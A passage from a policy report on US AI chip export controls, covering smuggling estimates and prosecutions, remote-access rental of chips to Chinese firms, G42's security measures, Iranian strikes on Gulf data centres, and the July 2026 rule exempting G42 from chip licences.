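### Estimates and prosecutions

The best-known estimate of smuggling comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In June 2025 it estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. CNAS relied largely on press investigations and other indirect evidence, because nobody has a count of smuggled chips. The range is so wide that the estimate is better evidence of substantial smuggling than of any particular number.

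Prosecutors have proved much less than that. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, or some 5,000 chips at about $31,000 each. Prosecutions lag behind smuggling and cover only what investigators find and can prove in court.

The largest allegation concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company that operates from Singapore. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the company as Chinese. On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. It accuses him and two co-defendants of diverting Nvidia servers to China for Megaspeed, its customers and others. Some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military, according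 to the US attorney quoted in *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows* (Gooding, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

Press reports put the quantities far above those in any earlier case. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* puts the number of banned chips moved into China at 240,000, mostly H100s and H200s. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. The $7.5 billion and $12 billion figures can both be right if the larger one includes chips that stayed outside China.

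If the 240,000 chips arrived evenly over three years, Megaspeed's network alone would account for 80,000 a year, more than half of CNAS's median for all smuggling in 2024. Either the true total was well above the median or the report overstates Megaspeed's share. The two figures probably include some of the same chips, so adding them together would count those chips twice.

The affair also affected policy. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* shows that officials were already preparing the November rule, but they issued it days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. (Nvidia has since reinstated him.) His resignation had increased concern that Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves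 to curb remote access* (2026). The rule added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted American companies that meet reporting requirements.

### The Indosat case

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a data centre in Jakarta. Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, one of Indonesia's largest mobile operators, had bought the chips, in 32 racks, for about $100 million. INF Tech told the newspaper that it did no military research and complied with American export controls.

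The deal appears to have been lawful under the rules of the time. Exporters needed no licence for Indonesia, Indosat was not a Chinese company, and the bureau did not treat rental as an export. But the November rule makes claims about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "significant but contestable". Indosat would now need a licence for new chips from any exporter and another to keep serving INF Tech at that scale, because 2,300 Blackwells are at least six times the limit.

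Ooredoo's involvement in the Jakarta site comes from a merger, not from a Gulf programme to export computing. In 2022 it and CK Hutchison, a Hong Kong conglomerate, merged their Indonesian mobile businesses. They control Indosat together, with Ooredoo holding slightly more of the joint company. That small difference may have mattered a good deal, because if CK Hutchison had been the ultimate parent, Indosat would have counted as a Chinese company under the 2023 rules and the exporter would have needed a licence from the start.

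The case is still relevant to Gulf projects because the arrangement was ordinary. Indosat needed customers for its chips, and INF Tech needed computing. A Gulf-financed data centre in Vietnam or Kazakhstan will also need customers, and Chinese AI companies are among the most likely to want its computing.

### No known case at a Gulf-built site

No public evidence links any data centre that Gulf investors built in a host country to diversion, purchase by a Chinese subsidiary or rental to a Chinese company. The table compares the evidence.

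| Evidence | Chips | Route | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS estimate for 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand; median 140,000 | Diversion | Estimate from indirect evidence |
| Reports on Megaspeed | 240,000 | Diversion | Press reports; charges against three people, untested in court |
| Texas prosecution | About 5,000, from the value | Diversion | Guilty pleas |
| INF Tech and Indosat | About 2,300 | Remote access | Press investigation |
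| Gulf-built sites in host countries | None known | None known | No public allegation known |

The last row is weak evidence of how such sites would behave. A clean record would mean more if several large sites with foreign tenants had already operated for a few years.

The missile allegation against G42 does not fill the gap either, since none of the reporting involves a data centre in a third country.

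Megaspeed's customers and alleged accomplices were spread over several countries, and it was a large and apparently welcome customer of Nvidia's while the alleged diversion took place. If the charges are true, Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed failed for years, even though Nvidia had ample opportunity to look closely. Host governments and Gulf financiers would start with less information about their tenants than Nvidia had about Megaspeed.

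### G42's safeguards

G42 has responded to these doubts with a set of security measures called the Regulated Technology Environment. When the United States approved G42's first 35,000 Blackwells in November 2025, G42 (2025) announced that this system would govern their use and that the system had approval under Commerce Department guidelines. The US State Department described it as "already operational" after the US and UAE governments met on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

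A month before the approval, Semafor described the security measures at G42's data centres in the UAE. G42 uses only hardware from Western countries and encrypts the computing systems to an American government standard. It keeps those systems physically separate from the cameras and cooling equipment, so that an intruder cannot reach the servers through a weak device. It screens customers, workers and visitors, and monitors how hard the chips are working, and a sudden change might reveal a customer training a model large enough to raise security concerns.

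The measures would work better against some routes than others. Locked buildings and an inventory of machines make it difficult to divert the machines. Customer screening should catch a buyer or tenant that is openly Chinese. Monitoring can detect a large training run, but a Chinese company that uses a finished model through an intermediary would look much like any other customer. Like every other operator, G42 would have to know who is behind each tenant.

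Critics object that G42 designed and runs the safeguards and has a strong commercial interest in being found compliant. G42 told Semafor that the system gives "verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse". Washington has approved the system, but there is no published audit that outsiders could use to check that claim.

Shared monitoring would address part of that complaint. The State Department said in March that G42 and its American partners were "exploring a common operating picture", which would presumably let both sides see the same information about the data centres. G42 had already mentioned a common operating picture "developed through close U.S.–UAE collaboration" in an announcement four months earlier. The monitoring tool was still a proposal in March, so the company may have meant a general understanding between the two governments.

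Nothing public shows that the Regulated Technology Environment or the planned monitoring covers a site outside the UAE. G42's announcement ties the system to the licensed chips, which were for projects in the UAE. In Kazakhstan, a state company runs Alem.Cloud, so G42's staff do not control who uses it. Microsoft would have helped run Olkaria and presumably applied its own customer checks. In Vietnam, the partners have not said who will run the three sites, so it is unclear whose safeguards would apply.

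The licence conditions behind the system lost much of their force in July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE to Country Group A:5. The November rule on remote access still applies to G42 because it covers data centres in any country. The bureau has threatened to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, which gives Abu Dhabi a reason to police its companies' projects both at home and abroad.

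### How much the route matters now

Since 15 January 2026, companies in China have been able to buy H200s, or chips of similar power, if the US Commerce Department approves. Before that, its default was to refuse. The new policy covers chips with a performance score below 21,000 and limited memory speed. It excludes Blackwells, which score more than 31,000.

An exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. The Chinese buyer must check its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Total shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.

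The volume limit allows very large sales. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could sell up to 500,000 in China, several times CNAS's median estimate of how many chips are smuggled in a year. The limit would stop rising once American customers switched to newer chips and stopped buying H200s.

Legal sales should make smuggled H200s less attractive, since a licensed buyer gets a warranty and doesn't risk prosecution. They will not end smuggling, because officials can still refuse an application and companies with military ties have little hope of approval. The Chinese authorities have also told companies not to buy a version of Nvidia's chips made for China, and in October 2025 customs officers were stepping up inspections to keep Nvidia chips out.

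The January rule does not ease exports to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which still face a presumption of refusal even for H200s. A company in Hangzhou can apply to import chips that its own Singapore branch would almost certainly be refused. The policy encourages Chinese companies to buy chips for use in China, and the main advantage foreign data centres still offer them is access to Blackwells and later chips.

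That advantage could be large. A 100 MW site with 35,000 Blackwells provides at least as much computing power as 70,000 H100s. That is at least half the computing power of all the chips smuggled in 2024, by CNAS's median estimate, even if every smuggled chip was an H100. If Chinese developers rented the whole site, it would matter more to China's AI industry than the chips in almost any smuggling case that prosecutors have brought.

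Such a rental would now need a licence, and a tenant of that size is hard to hide from an operator, a financier and an American chip supplier. G42 also has a lot to lose because its business depends on American chips. Smaller tenants are the more likely problem. Several customers with unclear owners could each rent a few racks and together obtain a useful amount of computing without any of them standing out, and an operator short of tenants has little commercial reason to investigate them.

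## March 2026 onward: Iranian attacks on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. By September Amazon had written off some of its customers' data in both countries. The war has made new data centres in the Gulf riskier and probably less profitable than American ones, but there is little sign that it has pushed Gulf money towards Africa or Asia.

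### The strikes and the long outage

The United States and Israel started the war in February by bombing Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. On 2 March, Amazon Web Services (AWS) confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the UAE and that another had landed near its site in Bahrain, Fortune (2026) reported. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

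Cloud companies plan for fires and power cuts by dividing each region into "availability zones", separate data centres that back each other up. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain, so the usual backups failed too (Christian, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, 2026). The software company Kong tried to move its Middle East service to Bahrain on 2 March, but essential Amazon services there were not responding either (Kong, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region*, 2026).

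Drones disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again in late March, and the whole region was offline by April. AWS waived its March charges, worth an estimated $150 million, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

Also in April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first 1 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus. It included a map of the supposed location with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)). Iran is not known to have hit the campus itself.

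A ceasefire collapsed in July, and on the 21st Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify the claim at the time (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). In September, Bloomberg reported in an article carried by the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah that satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centres there. Amazon's Bahrain cloud region was already offline, so the missiles probably interrupted little service, though they may have ended any chance of repair.

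On 15 September AWS said it could not recover any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had already moved, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026).

### What customers lost

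The clearest documented loss outside the Gulf was in Pakistan. The digital wallet SadaPay ran its systems on AWS in Bahrain, and around 24 March its app stopped working for every user. Profit's *Drone strikes in Gulf knock SadaPay offline* (2026) reported that cards and payments still worked, and the company later restored the app. SadaPay had stayed in Bahrain for three weeks after the first strike, although Amazon had advised customers to leave. A Pakistani bank that relied on an AI model in Bahrain would have lost it in the same way, though SadaPay's app is not known to have depended on AI chips there.

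No African company is known to have suffered a comparable outage. StatusGator, which monitors more than 7,000 online services, found 92 software providers that publicly reported disruption from the March strikes. Many of them serve customers in several countries.

Customers who moved in the first days mostly stayed in the Gulf. On 3 March the security company behind Whisper Security's *AWS Middle East Infrastructure Disruption* (2026) tested 30,910 customer web addresses on the affected Amazon networks and found 46 per cent of them down. Of the addresses tested, 8,301 had moved to new locations, though some of these were down too:

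| New location | Web addresses |
|---|---|
| UAE | 3,740 |
| Bahrain | 3,172 |
| United States | 341 |
| Germany | 262 |
| Canada | 262 |
| India | 181 |
| South Africa | 25 |
| Elsewhere or unknown | 318 |

The customers who chose Bahrain probably had to move again within weeks. On 26 March the security company Palo Alto Networks recommended that its customers in Bahrain move further away, to Amazon's regions in Europe or India (Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Access : AWS Bahrain Deployments* (2026)).

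Banks, hospitals and government bodies in the Gulf often have to keep their data inside the country, so some could not move it abroad and had to wait for local repairs. Christian suggests that governments may eventually change these laws to allow backups abroad.

The outage also makes the Emirati offer to store other governments' data less attractive. Kenya was to consider using that offer until Olkaria opened, and a Kenyan ministry would now have good reason to ask for a second copy outside the Gulf. This supports the case for computing in Kenya, but a backup in Europe would also work and would not require a new data centre.

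### How the war changes the returns

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100 MW AI data centre in each of ten countries. In July, Just Security published the model's estimate of a short war's effect. The model measures "life-cycle value", which is roughly the present value of the site's income over twelve years plus its value at the end of that period, after costs. For an American site, this is about $10 billion.

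Before the war, a developer needed about 22 months to go from project approval to running chips in the UAE, compared with 24 months in the United States. This two-month lead and other cost differences made the Emirati site worth 3.5 per cent more than the American one. The dollar figures below apply the model's percentages to $10 billion.

| | Before the war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
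| Extra delay | None | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in non-chip building costs | None | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance, per year | None | 0.5% of capital | 1% of capital |
| Value compared with a US site | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |
| The same in dollars | $350 million more | $170 million less | $780 million less |

A short war therefore reduces the value of the Emirati site by about $520 million, mostly because of the delay. A full 100 MW site can earn nearly $200 million a month, and income that arrives six months late is worth less to an investor. In the model, a six-month delay costs an American site $353 million.

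The other two costs are smaller. If the building and power equipment cost $1 billion and the machines $1.3 billion, as in the rough estimate for Kenya, a 10 per cent rise in building costs adds $100 million. Insurance at 0.5 per cent of the whole $2.3 billion costs $11.5 million a year, which has a present value of about $80 million over twelve years at a 10 per cent discount rate. Adding the cost of the delay brings the total to about $530 million, close to the model's figure.

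The insurance assumption may be too low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. If that is a yearly price, the rate is 5 per cent, ten times that in the short-war case. Insuring the whole site at that rate for twelve years would cost about $780 million in today's money, more than all the other wartime costs together. But such high prices rarely last, and an owner might insure only part of the site.

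The Emirati advantage may also have been smaller to begin with. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* estimated that total costs were similar in the UAE and the United States, and that American energy was cheaper. It left out differences in connection time, which is where the UAE gains most in the Carnegie model. The paper also noted that nobody had yet built a data centre of 100 MW or more in the UAE, so there was little evidence on how quickly anyone could.

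Demand matters more than any of this. In the model, a 5 per cent rise in revenue increases the value of a site by about 8.5 per cent, so an Emirati site could make up the short-war shortfall by earning 1 per cent more revenue than an American one, and the long-war shortfall by earning just under 5 per cent more. A state-backed owner can also accept a lower return than a private one. The bigger danger for the Gulf is that American cloud companies refuse to rent there at any price.

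### Building continues in Abu Dhabi

G42's data-centre company, Khazna, has finished two buildings for the campus's first 200 MW, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. In December 2026 the site was entering commissioning, the testing of power, cooling and other systems before normal use. The buildings could hold about 70,000 Blackwell chips, but the number installed is not public.

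Work on the campus had begun by May 2025, so the buildings took at least 19 months. If the first chips start running in the spring of 2027, the project will have taken about as long as the pre-war average of 22 months. Other developers may see longer delays, because this campus has had unusual political support and may have had a head start. Khazna had planned to have the 200 MW running by the end of 2026.

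The war has had more effect on the rest of the plan. In September six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the 5 GW project, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of one campus. Officials were considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. Three of the six said the redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors. G42 said work was progressing as planned but that it was keeping the details under review.

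Spreading out the sites would make it harder for one attack to disable them all, but also harder to train a single model on all 5 GW, because the chips would be farther apart. The first 1 GW is to stay where it is, however, and could hold about 350,000 Blackwell chips, so the revised plan still leaves room for very large training runs.

### Where Gulf money has gone since March

Gulf money is still paying for data centres at home, which suggests that the war has not driven it out of the region. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported in December that Khazna was also about to deliver a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, another emirate. In Saudi Arabia, Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from local and foreign investors in September, and Aramco has since bought its 49 per cent stake. Even Amazon is still expanding in the region, and said around the start of September that it would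 provide up to 50 MW in Saudi Arabia's first AI zone by 2028.

| Destination | Investment since March 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | First 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus | Buildings finished; not yet running |
| UAE | Khazna's 100 MW site in Ajman | Due for delivery |
| Saudi Arabia | $2.6 billion from Aramco for Humain | Due during 2026 |
| Mainly US developers, with some Gulf assets | MGX's $49 billion fund | Money raised; amount spent on data centres not public |
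| France | MGX's larger commitment to a Paris data centre | Sum not public |
| Egypt | $750 million site by Saudi-backed Magnom and a US partner | Announced |
| Kazakhstan | Possible G42 role at Ekibastuz | Talks; no sum public |

Gulf investors also continued to put money into the United States and Europe, as they had before the war. Abu Dhabi had already backed OpenAI's American data centres, and the 2025 agreement requires it to invest in the United States as it builds at home. According to Just Security, foreign projects may continue to look more attractive than domestic ones. Its examples are the Paris site, whose main customer is the French developer Mistral, and the Kuwaiti sovereign fund's spending on data infrastructure abroad. Neither investor is known to have given the war as its reason.

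There is even less evidence of a move towards African and Asian host countries. The only new African project with a disclosed value, in Egypt, is worth less than a third of Aramco's payment to Humain. Kenya's talks with Microsoft and G42 broke down over guaranteed payments during the war, which would be surprising if the UAE suddenly needed sites abroad. No public evidence links G42's agreements in Vietnam and India to the war.

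G42 still hopes to serve foreign customers from home. In October its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the UAE's infrastructure could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* noted that the campus announcement named no overseas customers. In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions* (July 2026), Soliman argued against the view in Washington that AI work should move somewhere safer. Gulf governments seem to agree with him, and in July the United States made it easier to build in the Gulf by dropping the chip licence requirement for G42.

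Foreign investors are more divided. An adviser to data-centre operators in the region told Bloomberg that some were continuing almost as before while others were waiting to see what happened. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, expects Western cloud companies to spread their sites more widely. He warned that without long-term commitments from those companies, the Gulf's giant projects could become expensive buildings without servers.

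A long war could still move money abroad, but Africa would not be the obvious destination. In the Carnegie model's long-war case, the UAE falls from first to sixth of ten, behind countries including the United States, Finland, Canada and India. None of the ten is African. The model's main lesson is that investors should go where they can switch on chips soonest, and by that standard the stalled Olkaria project counts against Kenya.

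## July 2026: the United States drops chip licences for G42

Since 10 July 2026, exporters have been able to send advanced AI chips to G42 in the UAE without an American licence. The permission ends on 6 April 2027 unless G42 becomes an American company or wins approval again. It covers only chips sent to the UAE. Chips for a G42 site in Kenya or Kazakhstan still fall under the American export rules for that country.

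### Who can now buy without a licence

The new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 (missile technology concerns) to A:5, the list of allies and close partners.

That move alone would have ended chip licensing for the whole UAE, because A:5 countries are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore wrote a separate requirement for the UAE. Exporters still need a licence to send advanced chips there unless the "ultimate consignee" (the party that finally takes delivery) and every end user are on a new list of approved recipients.

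Some recipients on the list can also use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a standing permission that replaces individual licences for many military and dual-use goods.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Other goods under STA | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and its cloud unit Core42 | No licence | No | Ends on 6 April 2027 |
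| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No licence | Yes | No end date; covers their subsidiaries |
| MGX | Licence needed | No | Bureau intends to review applications favourably |
| Everyone else | Licence needed | No | Can apply to join the list |

The eight American companies, which do not include Anthropic, got the best terms. Besides chips, they can bring in thermal cameras and other security equipment for their data centres under STA, while G42 would need another permission for the same controlled cameras.

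The bureau extended the American companies' approval to their subsidiaries but did not do the same for G42. G42's entry covers G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 has its own entry. Khazna, which is building the Abu Dhabi campus, is not listed. That may not matter if Khazna owns the buildings and Core42 owns the chips, but Khazna would need its own approval or a licence to receive chips for its own use.

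Companies that want to join the list can ask the bureau for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) notes that the bureau did not specify what applicants should submit, and advises them to describe their ownership, compliance programme and intended use of the goods.

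The bureau expected the whole rule, including its provisions on military and other goods, to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year. The number of chips involved could still be large, because one application can cover tens of thousands.

### Why this is not unrestricted access

Many accounts overstated what the rule does. Just Security wrote that it gave the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology, and that companies like G42 could now buy millions of chips and build huge data centres "at home and abroad". In *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), the law firm Squire Patton Boggs disputed press reports that controlled goods had become licence-free for the UAE. According to the firm, the rule widens access to licence exceptions for recipients that the bureau has approved, and leaves the underlying controls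 in place.

Just Security is right that the rule, unlike G42's 2025 licence, doesn't cap how many chips the company can import. G42 could legally buy more than the 100,000 a year it had wanted. In practice, its money, Nvidia's supply and the available buildings limit how many it can buy. Filling the first 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus with Blackwell chips would cost about $2.5 billion at the price ChinaTalk gives.

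But most Emirati companies still need a licence, and G42's exemption lasts only 270 days. The bureau kept its controls on particular uses and buyers, so a listed recipient cannot freely import chips for a weapons programme, for example. The rule does not cover data centres abroad.

The more serious criticism is that new chips imported without a licence also arrive without the conditions that used to come with one. Just Security points out that the US government had used those conditions to limit Chinese companies' remote access to Emirati data centres. From 10 July until the rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, G42 could have rented newly imported chips to Chinese companies without breaking any general American limit on volume. There is no public evidence that it did.

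The November rule closed most of that gap, but American officials still have less information than before. Through licence applications, they learned about shipments in advance and could add conditions. They can no longer do either for G42's purchases.

American officials may get some information from the common operating picture, a shared monitoring system planned for G42's data centres. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing in February that G42 had agreed to build it so that American policymakers could check for breaches of export rules, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The July rule did not make G42's exemption depend on that system.

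### The rule for a G42 site abroad

The list covers recipients "in the UAE", and the exemption applies to shipments "to or within" the country, so G42 can't use the exemption to equip a data centre in Vietnam. G42 also can't import chips into Abu Dhabi and then freely send them abroad, because that is a re-export, which needs a licence wherever a direct shipment would.

G42's nationality makes no difference in most host countries, because the bureau's worldwide rule on where a buyer is headquartered applies only to buyers from Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. The table combines the Country Groups in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* with the changes of November 2026. It applies to buyers with no Chinese parent and sites that will not serve Chinese customers above the new limit.

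| Destination | Country Group | Licence if G42 is the buyer | Licence if the buyer has its headquarters in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | A:5, with its own rule | No, until 6 April 2027 | No for the eight listed companies; yes for others |
| Kenya | B only | No | No |
| India | A:5 | No | No |
| Indonesia | B only | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | No, if the exporter meets reporting requirements |
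| Egypt | D:3 and D:4 | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | D:3 and D:4 | Yes | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | D:1 and D:3 | Yes | Yes |
| Uzbekistan | D:1 and D:3 | Yes | Yes |
| Vietnam | D:1 and D:3 | Yes | Yes |

Group B is a general list of most of the world's countries. It does not by itself trigger a chip licence requirement, and neither does D:3. Kazakhstan is also in A:4, a list of countries that cooperate on nuclear exports, but only membership in A:5 or A:6 brings an exemption.

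Kenya's position is now more secure. The November rule formally removed the unenforced worldwide licence requirement, along with most of the Diffusion Rule, so investors in Nairobi no longer have to worry that the Bureau of Industry and Security will start enforcing that requirement. The bureau has singled out five countries, including Indonesia, for diversion risk, and the commerce secretary can still add others.

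This can happen quickly. Indonesia was in the same position as Kenya until 19 November, but exporters now need a licence to send chips there unless the buyer is American or, according to Morrison Foerster, has an American ultimate parent. A Gulf company that wants to build in Jakarta is now at a disadvantage to an American one, which was not true when Indosat bought the Blackwell chips it rented to INF Tech.

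The July rule gives G42 a reason to build at home. G42 no longer needs a licence for advanced chips in Abu Dhabi, but it still needs one in Kazakhstan and Vietnam, where it can serve customers over the network from Abu Dhabi. The war gives it a reason to build abroad, because a data centre in Abu Dhabi is within range of Iranian missiles. The rule changed nothing in Kenya and India, where G42 already needed no licence.

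The change does not cover Saudi Arabia either, so exporters still need licences to supply Humain. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and other states to ask for similar treatment, and doubts that Washington can keep favouring the UAE over them.

### Why the United States did it

The bureau officially based the decision on the UAE's defence and trade ties with the United States. It cited the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, granted in September 2024, and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also called the UAE the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and credited it with more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. The bureau did not say how it reached that figure or whether it includes the UAE's 2025 promise to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years.

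The bureau also praised Emirati export controls. It keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to stop smugglers from diverting sensitive goods through the country's ports. This cooperation is a reason to trust the UAE with technology, though not obviously a reason to trust it more in July 2026 than a year earlier.

The war best explains the timing. The defence partnership was almost two years old and the investment promise dated from the previous year, but neither had got G42 more than a limited licence. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, approached the White House directly after the war began, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by TNW. Just Security describes the UAE as a "close and vocal supporter" of the United States in the war, and says American officials probably wanted to reward it. The rule's reference to Epic Fury supports that view.

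Investment also seems to have mattered, mainly as a condition for access to chips. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department authorised earlier chip sales only after pressing the UAE to honour its investment pledges. In July the Emirati trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, told Bloomberg that the country was ahead of schedule on its $1.4 trillion pledge. A large pledge alone was evidently not enough, since Saudi Arabia has promised $600 billion and still needs licences.

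Critics see another explanation in the business ties between Sheikh Tahnoon and the president's family, above all the $500 million investment in World Liberty Financial, the Trump and Witkoff families' cryptocurrency company. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee say at least $31 million of the first payment went to the Witkoffs, in addition to the $187 million for Trump family entities.

The companies also share people. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board after the investment. Another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while still working at G42.

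In a second deal, which World Liberty announced in May 2025, MGX would use World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer can earn interest on the dollars that buyers pay for the tokens. At 4 per cent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million, according to a Bloomberg estimate that the Senate Banking Democrats cite.

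The July rule, which came after the Senate report, strengthens the report's case in one respect. G42 and MGX are the only Emirati business groups that the bureau singled out for better treatment, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both.

Some of the ten policy actions that the report lists as benefiting the UAE also helped many other countries, so the list is weaker than its length suggests. The end of the Diffusion Rule removed import limits across most of the world, and the Treasury opened its pilot scheme for faster investment reviews to other foreign investors. The approvals of G42's first 35,000 Blackwell chips and of its investment in the American chip company Cerebras are more relevant because they benefited G42 in particular.

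Helberg rejected the charge at the February hearing. He said it wrongly assumed that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, because the United States wants to export AI chips. That explains why Washington sells chips to the UAE in general, but it does not show whether G42 received better terms, or received them sooner, than another buyer would have. Helberg was also speaking five months before the rule that exempted G42.

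The terms of the exemption suggest that it was not simply a favour to G42. American companies got permanent approval, while G42's runs out in nine months, and G42 may have to give up Emirati control to keep it. But a sale to American investors could also bring its present owners a great deal of money. Nobody has made an official finding of improper conduct. The family's interests, the war and the investment were all reasons to grant the exemption, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each influenced the decision.

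### Selling G42 to Americans

Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which is the main concession Just Security could identify. Just Security found no new Emirati commitments on security and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia.

Public reports of a possible sale began within days of the rule. On 15 July Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. On 4 September Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW's account of that report, G42 was also considering a new company in the United States and had made no final decision. G42 said it did not comment on confidential discussions or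 potential transactions.

No public report since then has named a buyer, a price or a signed agreement. In early December G42 had four months left.

G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and Silver Lake, but their minority stakes do not make it an American company. The bureau did not define what would, and its wording leaves some doubt about what happens after a sale. Its explanation of the rule says that G42 and Core42 must apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April, but the regulation ends their permission automatically on that date unless the bureau gives notice otherwise. (*BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the date as 10 April, but the regulation has 6 April.) G42 would therefore be wise to get the bureau's agreement in writing even if it finds a buyer.

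The choice of buyer could matter as much as the size of the stake. If one of the eight listed American companies bought a controlling share, G42 would become its subsidiary and share its approval under the rule. G42 would then get permanent access to chips and the use of STA. Microsoft is an obvious candidate, but no public report names it as the buyer. If an investment fund bought the majority instead, G42 would still need the bureau to act, because no fund is on the list.

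If G42's ultimate parent had its headquarters in the United States, exporters could also supply it without a licence in Indonesia and the other four countries singled out for diversion risk, as long as they met the reporting requirements. They would still need a licence in Kazakhstan and Vietnam. The American company Firebird needed one for its chips at Ekibastuz, in Kazakhstan.

If G42 missed the deadline, the machines it has already received would keep running, and it could still get American chips. It could ask for approval as an Emirati company, which the bureau has promised to decide on within 30 days, or go back to applying for ordinary licences, which would be slower, as G42 found in 2025.

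TNW argues that the main harm is the uncertainty, because no operator can finance a campus of several gigawatts if it has to keep earning its access to chips. This argument is probably overstated for the UAE, where the state can carry risks that a private lender would refuse, and where American companies with permanent approval are due to use much of the campus. It applies more strongly to G42's own share of the computing. If G42 doubts that the bureau will renew its permission, its safest course is to import as many chips as it can pay for and house before April.

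## Late 2026: who can cut these data centres off

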